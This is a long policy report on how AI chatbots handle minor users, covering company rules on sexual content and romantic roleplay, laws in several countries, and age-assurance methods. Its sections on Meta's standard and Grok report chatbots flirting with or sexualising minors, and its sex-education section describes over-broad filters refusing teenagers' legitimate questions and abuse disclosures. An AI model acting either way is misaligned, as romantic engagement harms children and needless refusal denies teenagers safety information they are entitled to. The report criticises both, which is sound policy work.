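| A summary of a novel about a love affair, without explicit detail | Does not apply | Does not apply |

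A developer needs both the graphic-content policy, which covers explicit stories, and the roleplay policy, which covers a chatbot pretending to be a minor's boyfriend, because neither policy covers the other case.

Neither title covers a chatbot that speaks as itself and tells a lonely teenager that it understands her better than her friends do. The other four don't either, since they deal with graphic violence, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and age-restricted goods. The set predates the August revision by five months. everyone.ai, one of the outside organisations that advised on the policies, has written its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance, which partly fills this gap. A developer who wants rules close to those of ChatGPT for Teens also needs a policy like that.

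The developer also has to decide what happens after the classifier flags something. OpenAI suggests filtering in real time and analysing user-generated content afterwards. A real-time filter can stop an explicit story before the teenager reads it, but if it abruptly blocks a romantic conversation, a fifteen-year-old may feel rejected. It is better for the chatbot to explain briefly that it is a program and can't be a partner, then offer to talk about something else.

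OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies. It also says that poorly defined rules can lead to overly broad filtering as well as gaps in protection. Developers tend to worry about the gaps, since these can lead to news coverage.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic avoids most of these choices in its own consumer product by closing it to minors. Claude app users must confirm that they are 18 or over. If a user says in a conversation that they are under 18, a classifier flags the statement for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor.

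Even an adults-only service needs a rule for how to talk to teenagers, because some get in. The service treats them as adults until they reveal their age. A fifteen-year-old who has learned that mentioning her age can get her account closed will leave it out, even when she asks about something for which it matters, such as a relationship with a thirty-year-old man. When a minor does reveal her age while asking an urgent question, the company should still have the model finish answering, and give a helpline if she needs one, before it closes the account. Anthropic needs a rule in any case, because other companies may serve minors with its models under the additional guidelines mentioned earlier.

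Google lets teenagers use Gemini, its chatbot, under stricter content rules than it applies to adults. It has also said that it has safeguards against conversations that could resemble a real relationship. OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Both companies accept that teenagers will use chatbots, and that a restricted version is better than a ban many of them would ignore. This argument is good where the restricted version works, but where it fails to protect teenagers, the company can hardly argue that they should not have been using the chatbot, because it chose to admit them.

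Meta provides the clearest example of a badly drafted rule. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, the "Content Risk Standards", that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children but not to describe sexual acts to them during roleplay. The rule permitted everything short of sex, including compliments that most parents would find alarming from an adult stranger.

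Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and removed them. But removing a permission does not forbid the behavior, and a model whose instructions no longer mention romance may still flirt if its training rewards engaging replies. Meta later announced temporary measures, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*: it would train its models to avoid sexual flirtation with minors and keep minors away from custom chatbots that other users had designed for sexual roleplay.

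The second measure deals with a problem that OpenAI's principles address only indirectly. When users can publish their own characters, a teenager can start a romantic conversation without asking for one, by picking a character whose creator has already written romance into it. Her first message may be just "hello". A platform that hosts such characters has to apply the minor-user rule to their instructions as well as to the conversation, and to hide unsuitable characters from minors.

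In October 2025, Meta announced that its AI would follow a standard for teenagers modelled on the PG-13 film rating. The comparison is easy for parents to understand but fits this rule poorly. A film rating covers what the audience watches, and a PG-13 film can contain a love story because the romance doesn't involve the viewer. A chatbot could stay within the same limits on language and nudity while telling a thirteen-year-old that it adored her. Meta seems to have recognised that content limits were not enough for AI characters. In January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to them while it worked on a new version, a step similar to Character.AI's restrictions.

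### A draft with its exceptions

These cases suggest a rule along the following lines:

This rule applies when the company treats a user as under 18 or the user gives an age under 18. The model must not write sexual scenes for the user. It must not play the user's romantic or sexual partner, in any genre and however mild the scene. It must not use romantic language towards the user, imply that it has feelings, or present itself as a replacement for other people. The model answers factual questions about bodies, sex, contraception, consent, sexual orientation and gender in as much detail as a good school textbook. It may discuss and write love stories without sexual scenes. If the user describes abuse or sexual pressure, the model responds to what happened and never treats the description as a violation. It suggests people who can help, other than the person the user fears. Parents, developers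 and users cannot remove the bans on sexual content and on romantic or sexual roleplay.

The textbook standard will annoy people on both sides, because school textbooks differ widely between countries and even between neighbouring towns. It is still more useful to a model than "age-appropriate", which only restates the problem. A company that has a particular curriculum in mind can name that instead.

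### Sex education, sexuality and abuse

The strongest objection to any such rule is that companies will enforce it too broadly, and the teenagers who most need information will lose it. A boy whose parents would throw him out for being gay has fewer places to ask than one who can talk to his parents about contraception, and he may have chosen the chatbot because it isn't a person who knows his family. Schools and libraries had the same problem for years with web filters that were meant to block pornography but also blocked pages on sexual health.

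As written, OpenAI's rules address much of this. The allowance for factual sex education still covers teenagers. In its own products, OpenAI also commits to "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". Emergency contraception is a fair example, because it works only for a few days after sex and a refusal to discuss it may delay a teenager by a day.

The duty to involve adults has limits too. OpenAI asks the model to encourage contact with parents, guardians and other trusted adults or professionals when credible risks arise. A boy asking whether he might be gay is not such a risk, so the model has no reason to urge him to tell his mother. If he asks it not to mention the subject again, he is asking for privacy, not for help concealing unsafe behaviour. A model could confuse the two, especially if its training examples of secrecy all involve drugs or self-harm, so training should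 include a few examples of harmless secrets.

For a girl whose stepfather is abusing her, the important words in that guidance are "other trusted adults or professionals". Advice to talk to her parents might put her in more danger, since her mother may not believe her or may tell him. A teacher, a doctor or a child-protection helpline is usually a safer first suggestion. The model won't have all the facts of her situation, so it should ask who she feels safe with before it suggests anyone. The principles direct teenagers in imminent danger to emergency services or crisis resources.

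Filters are more likely than the written rules to fail a girl who asks whether something that happened to her was assault. She may have to describe it in words that a filter for sexual content is built to detect. If the company filters her message and blocks it, she gets a warning about inappropriate content in reply to what may be her first disclosure. A company can prevent much of this by treating a match in a minor's message as a reason to check the context, and reserving automatic blocks for what the model is about to write. Because her message reports a crime against a child, a trained reviewer may still need to read it, with the aim of identifying a victim.

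The same distinction helps with sexual pressure between teenagers. A sixteen-year-old whose boyfriend keeps asking for naked pictures needs to be told directly that she can say no, that an image is hard to get back once she has sent it, and that the pressure is his fault. A model can say all this without producing sexual content. If it refuses because her request mentions a minor and nudity together, it misapplies the depicted-minor rule to a girl who is trying to avoid making such an image.

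There is little public evidence on how often teen versions refuse questions like these. OpenAI has begun to publish under-18 evaluations in its system cards, including some on sexual content, but a model that declines everything would get a perfect score on a test made up of requests it should decline. O'Leary reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That company figure shows how much they rely on its answers in general, but it doesn't separate out questions about sex. For now, the objection is very strong against keyword filters and much weaker against the text of OpenAI's rules. It is unclear how far it applies to the products teenagers use.

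Competition is unlikely to correct overly restrictive rules for minors. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects those who impose such rules to be less competitive. Adults who can't get an answer may well cancel their subscriptions, but minors often don't have one. A fourteen-year-old who can't find out whether her first pelvic exam will hurt is also unlikely to complain to a parent who pays for the service.

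## What the law requires under each rule

The law does little to correct over-strict rules. Nearly every statute in this area penalises a company for what its product generates, and hardly any penalises it for refusing to answer a teenager's question about contraception. Legislatures and courts treat the two rules separately. They justify bans on sexual depictions of minors mainly by the harm to children, and limits on access by the age of the reader or viewer. A company can therefore comply fully with one body of law while breaking the other.

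### Depictions of minors in American law

In New York v. Ferber (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a state ban on distributing sexual films and photographs of children under 16, even when the material was not obscene. Sexual material is obscene, and can be banned even if it depicts only adults, when it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Court allowed a wider ban on material depicting children because making it requires abusing a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. The Court limited this reasoning to visual recordings of real conduct and said that written descriptions remain constitutionally protected unless they are obscene.

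Congress later extended the ban to images that only appeared to show a minor. The Court struck down that extension in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), because an image made without any child records no crime and has no victim in its production. The government had argued that such images might encourage abusers, but the Court held that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify banning speech. The Court therefore decided the case on the disputed causal link between such images and abuse, which a company can leave aside when it sets its policy.

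The ruling did not address images altered to show an identifiable child, such as a school photograph that someone has turned into a sexual image, because nobody had challenged the part of the statute that covers them. Several federal appeals courts have since upheld that part.

Congress replaced the rejected provision in 2003. Federal law now bans computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer could not distinguish from a real minor engaged in sexual conduct, but a defendant can escape conviction by proving that no actual child was used. A separate offence covers obscene images of minors, including drawings, even if the child does not exist. The obscenity offence is the safer basis for prosecuting a wholly generated image.

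The Supreme Court hasn't decided how Ashcroft applies to generative models. It is harder to say that no child was involved if a model was trained on photographs of real children, or on real abuse images that a filter missed. In United States v. Anderegg, a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled in February 2025 that the government could not prosecute a man for privately possessing obscene generated images at home, but let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. The government appealed. A final ruling in the man's favour on private possession would help a chatbot company little, since it delivers images to customers over the internet.

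The law restricts text much less than images. A written story can be obscene without pictures, as the Supreme Court held in Kaplan v. California (1973), and in 2022 a federal appeals court largely upheld the convictions of a man whose website published sexual stories about children. But prosecutors have to prove obscenity, and a story with serious literary value is not obscene. Much of what the depicted-minor rule forbids in a text-only chatbot is probably lawful in the United States. Companies that forbid it do so by choice, and they should not tell users that the law requires every refusal.

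Federal law also requires providers to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they have actual knowledge of it, but the statute doesn't require them to search for it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images of real people, including generated ones, with separate provisions for minors. Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

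### British law and the tools themselves

Britain avoided the American problem by basing its ban on how an image looks. Since 1994, its law on indecent photographs of children has included "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats them as one. A separate offence, created in 2009, covers possessing certain pornographic drawings and cartoons of children. Neither offence covers a purely written story, which falls under the older and seldom used law on obscene publications.

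In 2026, Parliament extended the law on child sexual abuse images to the software that makes them. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act, headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" such images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives a maximum sentence of five years. The wording covers a general image model that someone has retrained to create these images, but seems not to cover one that someone only misuses.

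The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences* explains that it comes into force in stages and that many offences need further regulations first. On 25 August, the official text still marked section 72 as "Prospective", meaning not yet in force. The older offences apply in the meantime.

Some countries' laws on sexual material involving minors also cover text. Australia's federal criminal law, for example, covers material that depicts or describes a child in a sexual context. A company that offers the same text product everywhere therefore has both legal and ethical reasons to extend its depicted-minor rule to writing.

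### The European ban that began in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Both ban certain AI systems because of the sexual images they can produce. One concerns realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. The other concerns CSAM and applies regardless of consent or whether anyone is identifiable.

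The ban uses the definition of CSAM in a 2011 directive, which covers anyone who is under 18 or appears to be a child. The directive defines the material mainly as visual, so a chatbot that produces only text is probably outside the prohibition. For images, the definition supports the earlier drafting advice that the rule should still apply when a figure looks like a child but is stated to be an adult.

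The final text of the EU ban on AI "nudification" apps sets different tests for the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. It is narrower than the European Commission's summary, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, which makes the ban sound absolute by saying that such systems "cannot be placed on the market", put into service or used in the Union.

A supplier breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce the material. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification. An organisation that uses the system (a "deployer" under the AI Act) breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material. People acting privately are not deployers under the Act, so ordinary criminal law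 applies to them instead.

The test for suppliers matters most to mainstream companies, because none of them intends its image generator to make abuse material. The regulation lists measures that could count as safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. The supplier must also anticipate foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards and correct misuse that it sees or hears about. An image tool that behaved as Grok reportedly did in early 2026 would have difficulty meeting this standard.

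The word "demonstrably" will probably cause companies the most work. A company that trained its model carefully but kept no record of the results could struggle to prove that a safe product is safe. The regulation allows testing under an exception that also covers police work.

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta for information about "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. It acted under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, so its first action dealt with how people find these apps. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so suppliers cannot yet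 be sure which safeguards are enough.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the new prohibitions and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its list of bans. The criticism has some force, and the haste may be one reason so much now depends on draft guidelines.

The Union is also rewriting its criminal law on child sexual abuse. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 that extends the offences to AI-generated material, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*. EUbusiness noted at the time that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, still had to adopt it formally. The AI Act ban does not depend on formal adoption, because the ban uses the 2011 definition.

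### What American courts allow for young audiences

Laws that protect minors as viewers can restrict sexual material that adults may lawfully buy. In Ginsberg v. New York (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a luncheonette owner who had sold a 16-year-old boy two magazines with pictures of nude women. The Court held that a state may keep sexual material that is "harmful to minors" from people under 17 even if it is not obscene for adults. Nobody claimed that the magazines showed children or that making them had harmed anyone.

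Whether a model generated the material hardly matters under this law, because the reasoning in Ginsberg depends on who receives it and not, as in Ashcroft, on how an image was made. New York's statute also covered explicit written accounts, so text has less protection here than under the law on depictions.

Ginsberg dealt with a face-to-face sale, while Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025) concerned a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The majority treated the burden on adults as incidental to keeping minors out. The dissenters would have applied the strictest test, because adults have a constitutional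 right to see this material and the law makes them identify themselves first.

It is unclear how the Texas threshold applies to a general chatbot. A website's pages can be counted, but a chatbot creates its output on request, and sexual conversations may be a tiny share of the total. A site that offers only erotic roleplay is much more likely to cross the threshold.

A nonsexual romantic message from a chatbot is not "harmful to minors" in the sense of Ginsberg, and in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) the Court refused to create a similar category for violent video games. A state that banned romantic roleplay with minors would have to defend the ban on other grounds, perhaps by arguing that it regulates a product's design. Courts haven't settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge declined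 to hold that it is. The First Amendment restrains governments, so none of this limits a company's own minor-user rule.

### California's two chatbot laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), one of the first state laws to regulate companion chatbots, defines them as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. It probably covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the exemption for productivity tools applies only to systems used for nothing else.

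An operator must tell any user it "knows is a minor" that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

The SB 243 clause is far narrower than the minor-user rule. A chatbot could write an explicit story for a fifteen-year-old, or play her boyfriend for months, without breaching the clause, provided it produced no explicit images and never told her to have sex. Other laws might still apply, such as the federal law that makes it a crime to knowingly send obscene material to someone under 16. But a company policy copied from SB 243 would leave out most of what OpenAI forbids.

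Most of the law's duties apply from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. Newsom said he worried that the bill might amount to a complete ban on chatbots for minors. That was a reasonable reading, since no company can promise that its model will never fail.

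Eleven months later Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). As the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains, the new law removes the duties that depended on knowing a user was a minor. An operator must instead either determine each user's age by one of several specified methods or give every user the protections designed for children.

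Those protections go well beyond sexual content. By default, a child's account has no push notifications and no memory that persists between conversations, with some allowance for users aged 16 and over. Continuous use stops after one hour and daily use after two. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. By turning memory off by default, California decided against the argument of OpenAI's O'Leary that memory helps a chatbot protect teenagers. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* adds that operators need independent child-safety audits and annual risk assessments, and must tell parents when a child disables safety settings.

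SB 1119 was not yet in effect in December 2026. Ordinary California statutes signed in September take effect on 1 January at the earliest, and the title recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) includes no urgency declaration to bring that date forward. The duties in SB 243 apply until SB 1119 takes effect.

Like California, New York regulates companion chatbots. Since November 2025, it has required them to have a self-harm protocol and to remind users regularly that the chatbot is not human. These duties cover users of every age. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require operators to verify every user's age. The federal children's privacy law already applies to chatbots, but it governs personal data from children under 13 and contains no rule on sexual content.

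### Britain, Australia and the European Union

The British Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age assurance wherever a service allows pornographic images or videos. Since January 2025, the duty has applied to services that publish their own pornography, including material a tool generates in response to a prompt. Since July 2025, it has also applied to platforms where users share pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, judges a method by whether it is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, and does not accept users simply stating their age.

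These duties exclude text-only pornography. A chatbot that generates explicit pictures for British users therefore has to check their ages, but one that writes explicit stories does not have to under these provisions. The distinction is odd for companion products, where a text conversation may affect a teenager more than a picture would, and a company has no good reason to copy it into its own policy.

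Australia's rules fit chatbots better because they cover conversation as well as imagery. Industry codes registered by the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online-safety regulator, have applied to AI companions since 9 March 2026. They require services that could engage in sexually explicit conversations to keep minors out of those conversations, using age assurance where it is needed. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million.

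The European Union has no equivalent rule for companion chatbots. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to protect their privacy, safety and security, and Commission guidelines of July 2025 recommend age verification for pornography. The Act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, so a private conversation with a chatbot may fall outside the definition. An app where users publish characters for others is more likely to fall within it. The AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that used declarations of love to get money from thirteen-year-olds might break that rule, but a case based on ordinary flirtation would be hard to prove.

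### When the duty begins

For product designers, the most important difference between these laws is how much a company must find out about its users' ages. A *knows* standard imposes duties once the company actually knows that a user is a minor. A *should know* standard imposes them once a reasonable company would have realised it from the available signs. A *must check* standard requires the company to establish every user's age before allowing access to the restricted feature, even if nothing suggests that the user is a minor.

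| Law on minor users | When the duty begins | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | When the operator knows that the user is a minor | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | For every user, by checking age or by treating everyone as a child | Signed; in effect from 1 January 2027 at the earliest |
| Texas age-verification law | For every visitor to a site above the one-third threshold | In force; upheld in Paxton |
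| UK Online Safety Act | For every user of a service that allows pornographic images or videos | In force since 2025 |
| Australian codes | Before a user reaches sexually explicit conversation | In force since March 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | When minors can access the platform; no general duty to collect extra data to find them | In force |

The "should know" standard predates the internet. The statute in *Ginsberg* applied to a seller who had reason to know that a customer was a minor, or who had grounds for believing it that called for further inquiry. It excused an honest mistake if the seller had made a reasonable attempt to establish the customer's age. A shopkeeper could meet this standard by looking at the customer. A chatbot company can't see its customers, but unlike the shopkeeper, it has a record of everything they have told it.

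A *knows* standard is the easiest to meet, and it protects adults' privacy because they don't have to prove their age. Its great weakness is that it rewards companies for not knowing how old their users are. A company that builds a system to predict age may learn that thousands of its users are minors and take on legal duties that a competitor avoids by never checking. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which reduces this incentive, but it is hard to prove that a company chose not to check.

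SB 243 doesn't define "knows", and it is also unclear whether a company knows something that only its software has processed. If a user tells a chatbot "I'm fifteen" and no employee sees the message, a court might or might not attribute that knowledge to the company. It is even less clear whether an age-prediction score of 70% counts as knowledge. The prudent course is to treat both the statement and the prediction as knowledge, because a jury is unlikely to sympathise with a company that ignored its own system.

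Legislators can also give companies knowledge of a user's age. Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act signed in October 2025, requires operating systems to pass a user's age bracket to apps from January 2027. A developer that receives the signal counts as actually knowing the bracket, so even a *knows* standard will soon cover companies that choose not to ask users their age.

Under *must check*, a company no longer benefits from not knowing a user's age, but every adult has to go through the checks and hand over personal data. The rule also works only as well as the checks do. SB 1119 softens it by letting a company skip the checks if it keeps the children's default settings on for each user until it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. The test is still what the company knows, but a company that is unsure must keep the children's settings on.

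### A company that asks only for a date of birth

Suppose four users sign up for a small company's companion chatbot, which can write erotica and generate explicit pictures of fictional adults. The company asks new users for their date of birth but doesn't verify it. Users who enter a date that makes them 18 or over get both features, and everyone else gets a restricted version.

| User | Knows | Should know | Must check |
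|---|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old who enters her real date of birth | Duties apply | Duties apply | Duties apply, and the restricted version may satisfy them |
| A 15-year-old who claims to be 27 and gives no hint of his age | No duties | Probably no duties | The company has failed to check him |
| A 15-year-old who claims to be 27 and later says she turns 16 next week | Disputed until a court decides whether the software's knowledge counts | Duties apply from that message at the latest | The company has failed to check her |
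| A 40-year-old who enters his real date of birth | No duties | No duties | The company has failed to check him too |

Under *knows*, a company can legally give all its sexual content to a boy who claims to be 27 and gives no hint that he is younger. *Should know* probably excuses the company too, unless its market makes it unreasonable to rely on his stated age alone. A company that advertises its app with cartoon characters on a platform full of schoolchildren has more reason to doubt his claim than one that sells its app to retired people. Only *must check* protects him, provided the check works.

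The company can do the most about the girl who mentions her birthday without buying new technology, because it already has her message. If it starts the restricted version as soon as a user states an age under 18, it meets the *should know* standard in her case and avoids arguing in court about whether information given to a model counts as the company's knowledge. It should also keep the restricted version on in later conversations, because a reset the next morning would look like a deliberate choice to disregard her age.

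The adult's row is surprising because the company breaks a *must check* law even though he isn't harmed. It does so by giving him explicit pictures after only taking his word for his age. In Britain, offering the picture feature without age checks puts the company in breach from the first day, even if every customer turns out to be over 40. Nothing the model does afterwards can fix this, because the law requires the company to check users' ages before giving them access.

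The company could switch off explicit pictures in Britain, explicit pictures and text in Australia, and neither in California until 2027. This would be the cheapest way to comply, but the same fifteen-year-old would face different rules depending on where she lives, and each new statute would require another change. It would be better to build one age check for explicit pictures and text and apply it everywhere. The ban on romantic roleplay needs a separate decision, since few of these laws require it and a legal duty may be years away.

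SB 1119's alternative, treating all Californians as children, will not suit this product either. Adult customers would lose the chatbot's memory and have to stop after two hours a day. People who pay for a companion that remembers them would probably leave, so the company will end up checking ages.

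## Ways of finding out a user's age

A company that has to check ages can choose among five methods, listed here from least to most demanding for the user: age declaration; age prediction; signals from parents, app stores or devices; facial age estimation; and age verification. The more demanding methods tend to be more accurate, but they also create more sensitive data and exclude more people.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical error | Who has trouble with it |
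|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age declaration | A date of birth that the user types | An exact age without evidence | A minor claims to be older | Almost nobody |
| Age prediction | Account data and behaviour | A judgment that the user is probably under or over 18 | An adult behaves like a typical teenager, or the reverse | New users with little history, and adults with unusual habits |
| Signals from parents, app stores or devices | A setting that someone else entered | An age band | The setting is wrong, or another person is using the device | Minors whose parents set nothing up |
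| Facial age estimation | A selfie | An estimated age in years | The estimate is several years too high or too low | Young adults, and people without a usable camera |
| Age verification | An identity document or official record | A date of birth, or only "over 18" | The document belongs to someone else | People without documents |

Companies use these names loosely. According to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*, OpenAI's "age prediction" is the same kind of system that the industry calls "age inference". A company buying an age check should ask what data it uses, because this may not be clear from the name.

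### Age declaration

The software calculates an age from the date of birth the user enters. Most errors overstate the user's age, because only minors gain access by misstating it. In 2022 Ofcom, the British regulator, found that about a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that listed them as 18 or over.

Some children recorded as adults never claimed to be adults. An eleven-year-old who says she is 13 to open an account will turn 18 in the company's records when she is 16. If the company automatically opens adult features to users when their recorded age reaches 18, she will get access to them then.

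Self-declaration asks users only for their date of birth and excludes almost nobody, so companies keep it even where regulators refuse to accept it as proof of adulthood. It is also good evidence that a user is a minor, because a user who says he is 15 is probably telling the truth.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Age prediction requires nothing new from the user, because the company already has the data. OpenAI's January announcement named four signals: account age, hours of activity, usage patterns and stated age. The help page adds a fifth, the general topics the user talks about. OpenAI doesn't explain how each signal relates to age, though some of the connections are easy to guess. For example, a user who is inactive during school hours and asks about algebra homework in the evening is more likely to be a teenager.

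A model combines the signals into an estimate, and ChatGPT then treats the account as under 18 or as adult. Users can see the resulting category in their settings but can't edit their date of birth there. The prediction can override a stated age, so an account with an adult date of birth may still be placed in ChatGPT for Teens. The prediction can also change, and OpenAI may move someone who has long used the adult version to the teen one. It then sends them an email and a prompt to verify.

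An adult placed in ChatGPT's under-18 experience because the age prediction was wrong or inconclusive can verify their age through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. If the user submits a document, Persona reads the date of birth and compares the photograph with the selfie. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections. OpenAI stops running age prediction on any account that has completed the check.

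ChatGPT therefore applies a weak check to everyone and a stronger one to a few. This spares most adults from showing a document, but it relies on the weak check to find the minors, so a fifteen-year-old whom the model misclassifies as an adult is never sent to Persona.

The stronger check is less available than OpenAI first suggested. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always" have a quick way to confirm their age. By late November, it was telling users on its help page that availability varied by account. It guarantees the option there to adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version, and tells others to look in their settings.

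### What OpenAI has not explained

Neither the announcement nor the help page explains how OpenAI learned the true ages of the people whose accounts it used for training. These ages are the labels the model learns to predict, and each likely source of them has a flaw. If OpenAI used stated ages, it labelled every teenager who had claimed to be an adult as one, and trained the model to treat their behaviour as adult. Persona's results are more trustworthy but probably come mostly from adults who were contesting a prediction. Accounts linked to a parent are a good source of data on real teenagers, but those teenagers may be unusually well supervised.

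OpenAI expects to improve the model after release by watching which signals help. But it is more likely to learn of adults it wrongly flagged than of minors it missed, because the adults have a reason to prove their age and the minors have every reason to keep quiet. Unless OpenAI separately tests the model on users whose ages it knows, it could reduce complaints from adults while missing as many minors as before.

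The two pages also give no error rates. Journalists have reported an overall figure, but it can hide large differences between groups. An adult who works nights or a teacher who discusses homework all day may be mistaken for a minor, while a teenager who has left school for a job may look like an adult in both hours and topics. Outsiders can't tell how often the system misjudges such people, or whether it is less accurate in some languages or countries.

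### What text and speech reveal about age

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several systems could tell under-18s from adults using conversation alone. The researchers built a set of 8,328 Chinese dialogues. In the 1,665 used for testing, about half of them by minors, no speaker directly gave an age or school stage, so the systems had to rely on hints such as timetables, exams, parental rules, jobs and rent.

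The hard part is telling whom a hint about age describes. A mother may mention her daughter's maths test, or a man of thirty may remember his own school days. Zhang and colleagues had a language model quote the words behind each conclusion and reject evidence about anyone but the current speaker. Their system found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the users it flagged were minors. With a plain prompt, the same model found 88% of the minors, and 83% of the users it flagged were minors. Without the requirement to quote evidence, their system found 86% of the minors. Quotations would also help a company explain a decision to an adult who disputes it.

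These numbers would look worse in most products. The rates imply that the system wrongly flagged about 6% of adults. If one user in ten were a minor, it would flag about 90 minors and 56 adults out of every 1,000 users, so more than a third of those flagged would be adults.

The dialogues are also synthetic. The researchers generated them from anonymised requests for help and from textbooks and courses, and they don't claim that the results carry over to a live platform. A real teenager who wants sexual content has a reason to hide his age and may be practised at it. When the evidence was insufficient, the system classed the speaker as an adult, which is the opposite of OpenAI's default. A company that copied the method would have to change that rule.

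Human readers did no better. Zhang and colleagues gave 50 adults a harder set of 40 dialogues, and on average they classified 72.6% correctly. On the borderline dialogues they managed 54.8%, little better than chance. Moderators are therefore unlikely to settle many doubtful cases by reading the chat.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, used a simpler method to pick out Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. The researchers prompted a language model to accept one direct statement of age, one very strong clue plus a moderate one, or at least three moderate clues. The prompt gave little weight to slang and emotional tone. The researchers treated the result as a rough screen, not a verified age. Their ranking of clues is still a good starting point for a company, because a careless classifier would rely heavily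 on slang and drama.

Young children often talk to AI systems instead of typing, but current models are poor at judging age from their voices. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested three audio-capable language models on recordings of children under 13. The models judged the speaker to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of audio responses, depending on the model and the test. Every model that gave answers judged some children aged 5 to 11 to be over 18.

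Two of the failures Stewart and colleagues found would be easy to overlook. During the research, the provider of one model replaced it with a successor that refused almost every question about age. Another model gave an age in years that didn't match its answer about whether the child was above a threshold. A company that had tested either model only once would have had a broken age check without knowing it. Stewart and colleagues conclude that companies should test the whole age-checking system, not just the model inside it.

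### Signals from parents, app stores and devices

An app can look up the age a parent gave when linking an account or setting up a child's phone, and it usually receives an age range. The child doesn't have to do anything, and the app collects very little data, but the company that runs the device or app store keeps a record of the whole family.

Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, whoever sets up a device states the user's age or date of birth. The operating system then gives apps one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult. Nobody has to check the entry, so the band is only as accurate as what that person entered. The law moves age declaration from the app to the device, where a parent is more likely to be present. But a teenager who sets up his own phone can still give a false date, and a child using a parent's tablet appears to be an adult.

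The Australian government funded a test of age checks called the Age Assurance Technology Trial. It covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Some vendors used parental controls or device settings to support an age estimate, but the trial's *Part D* reports that none of these signals counted as authoritative.

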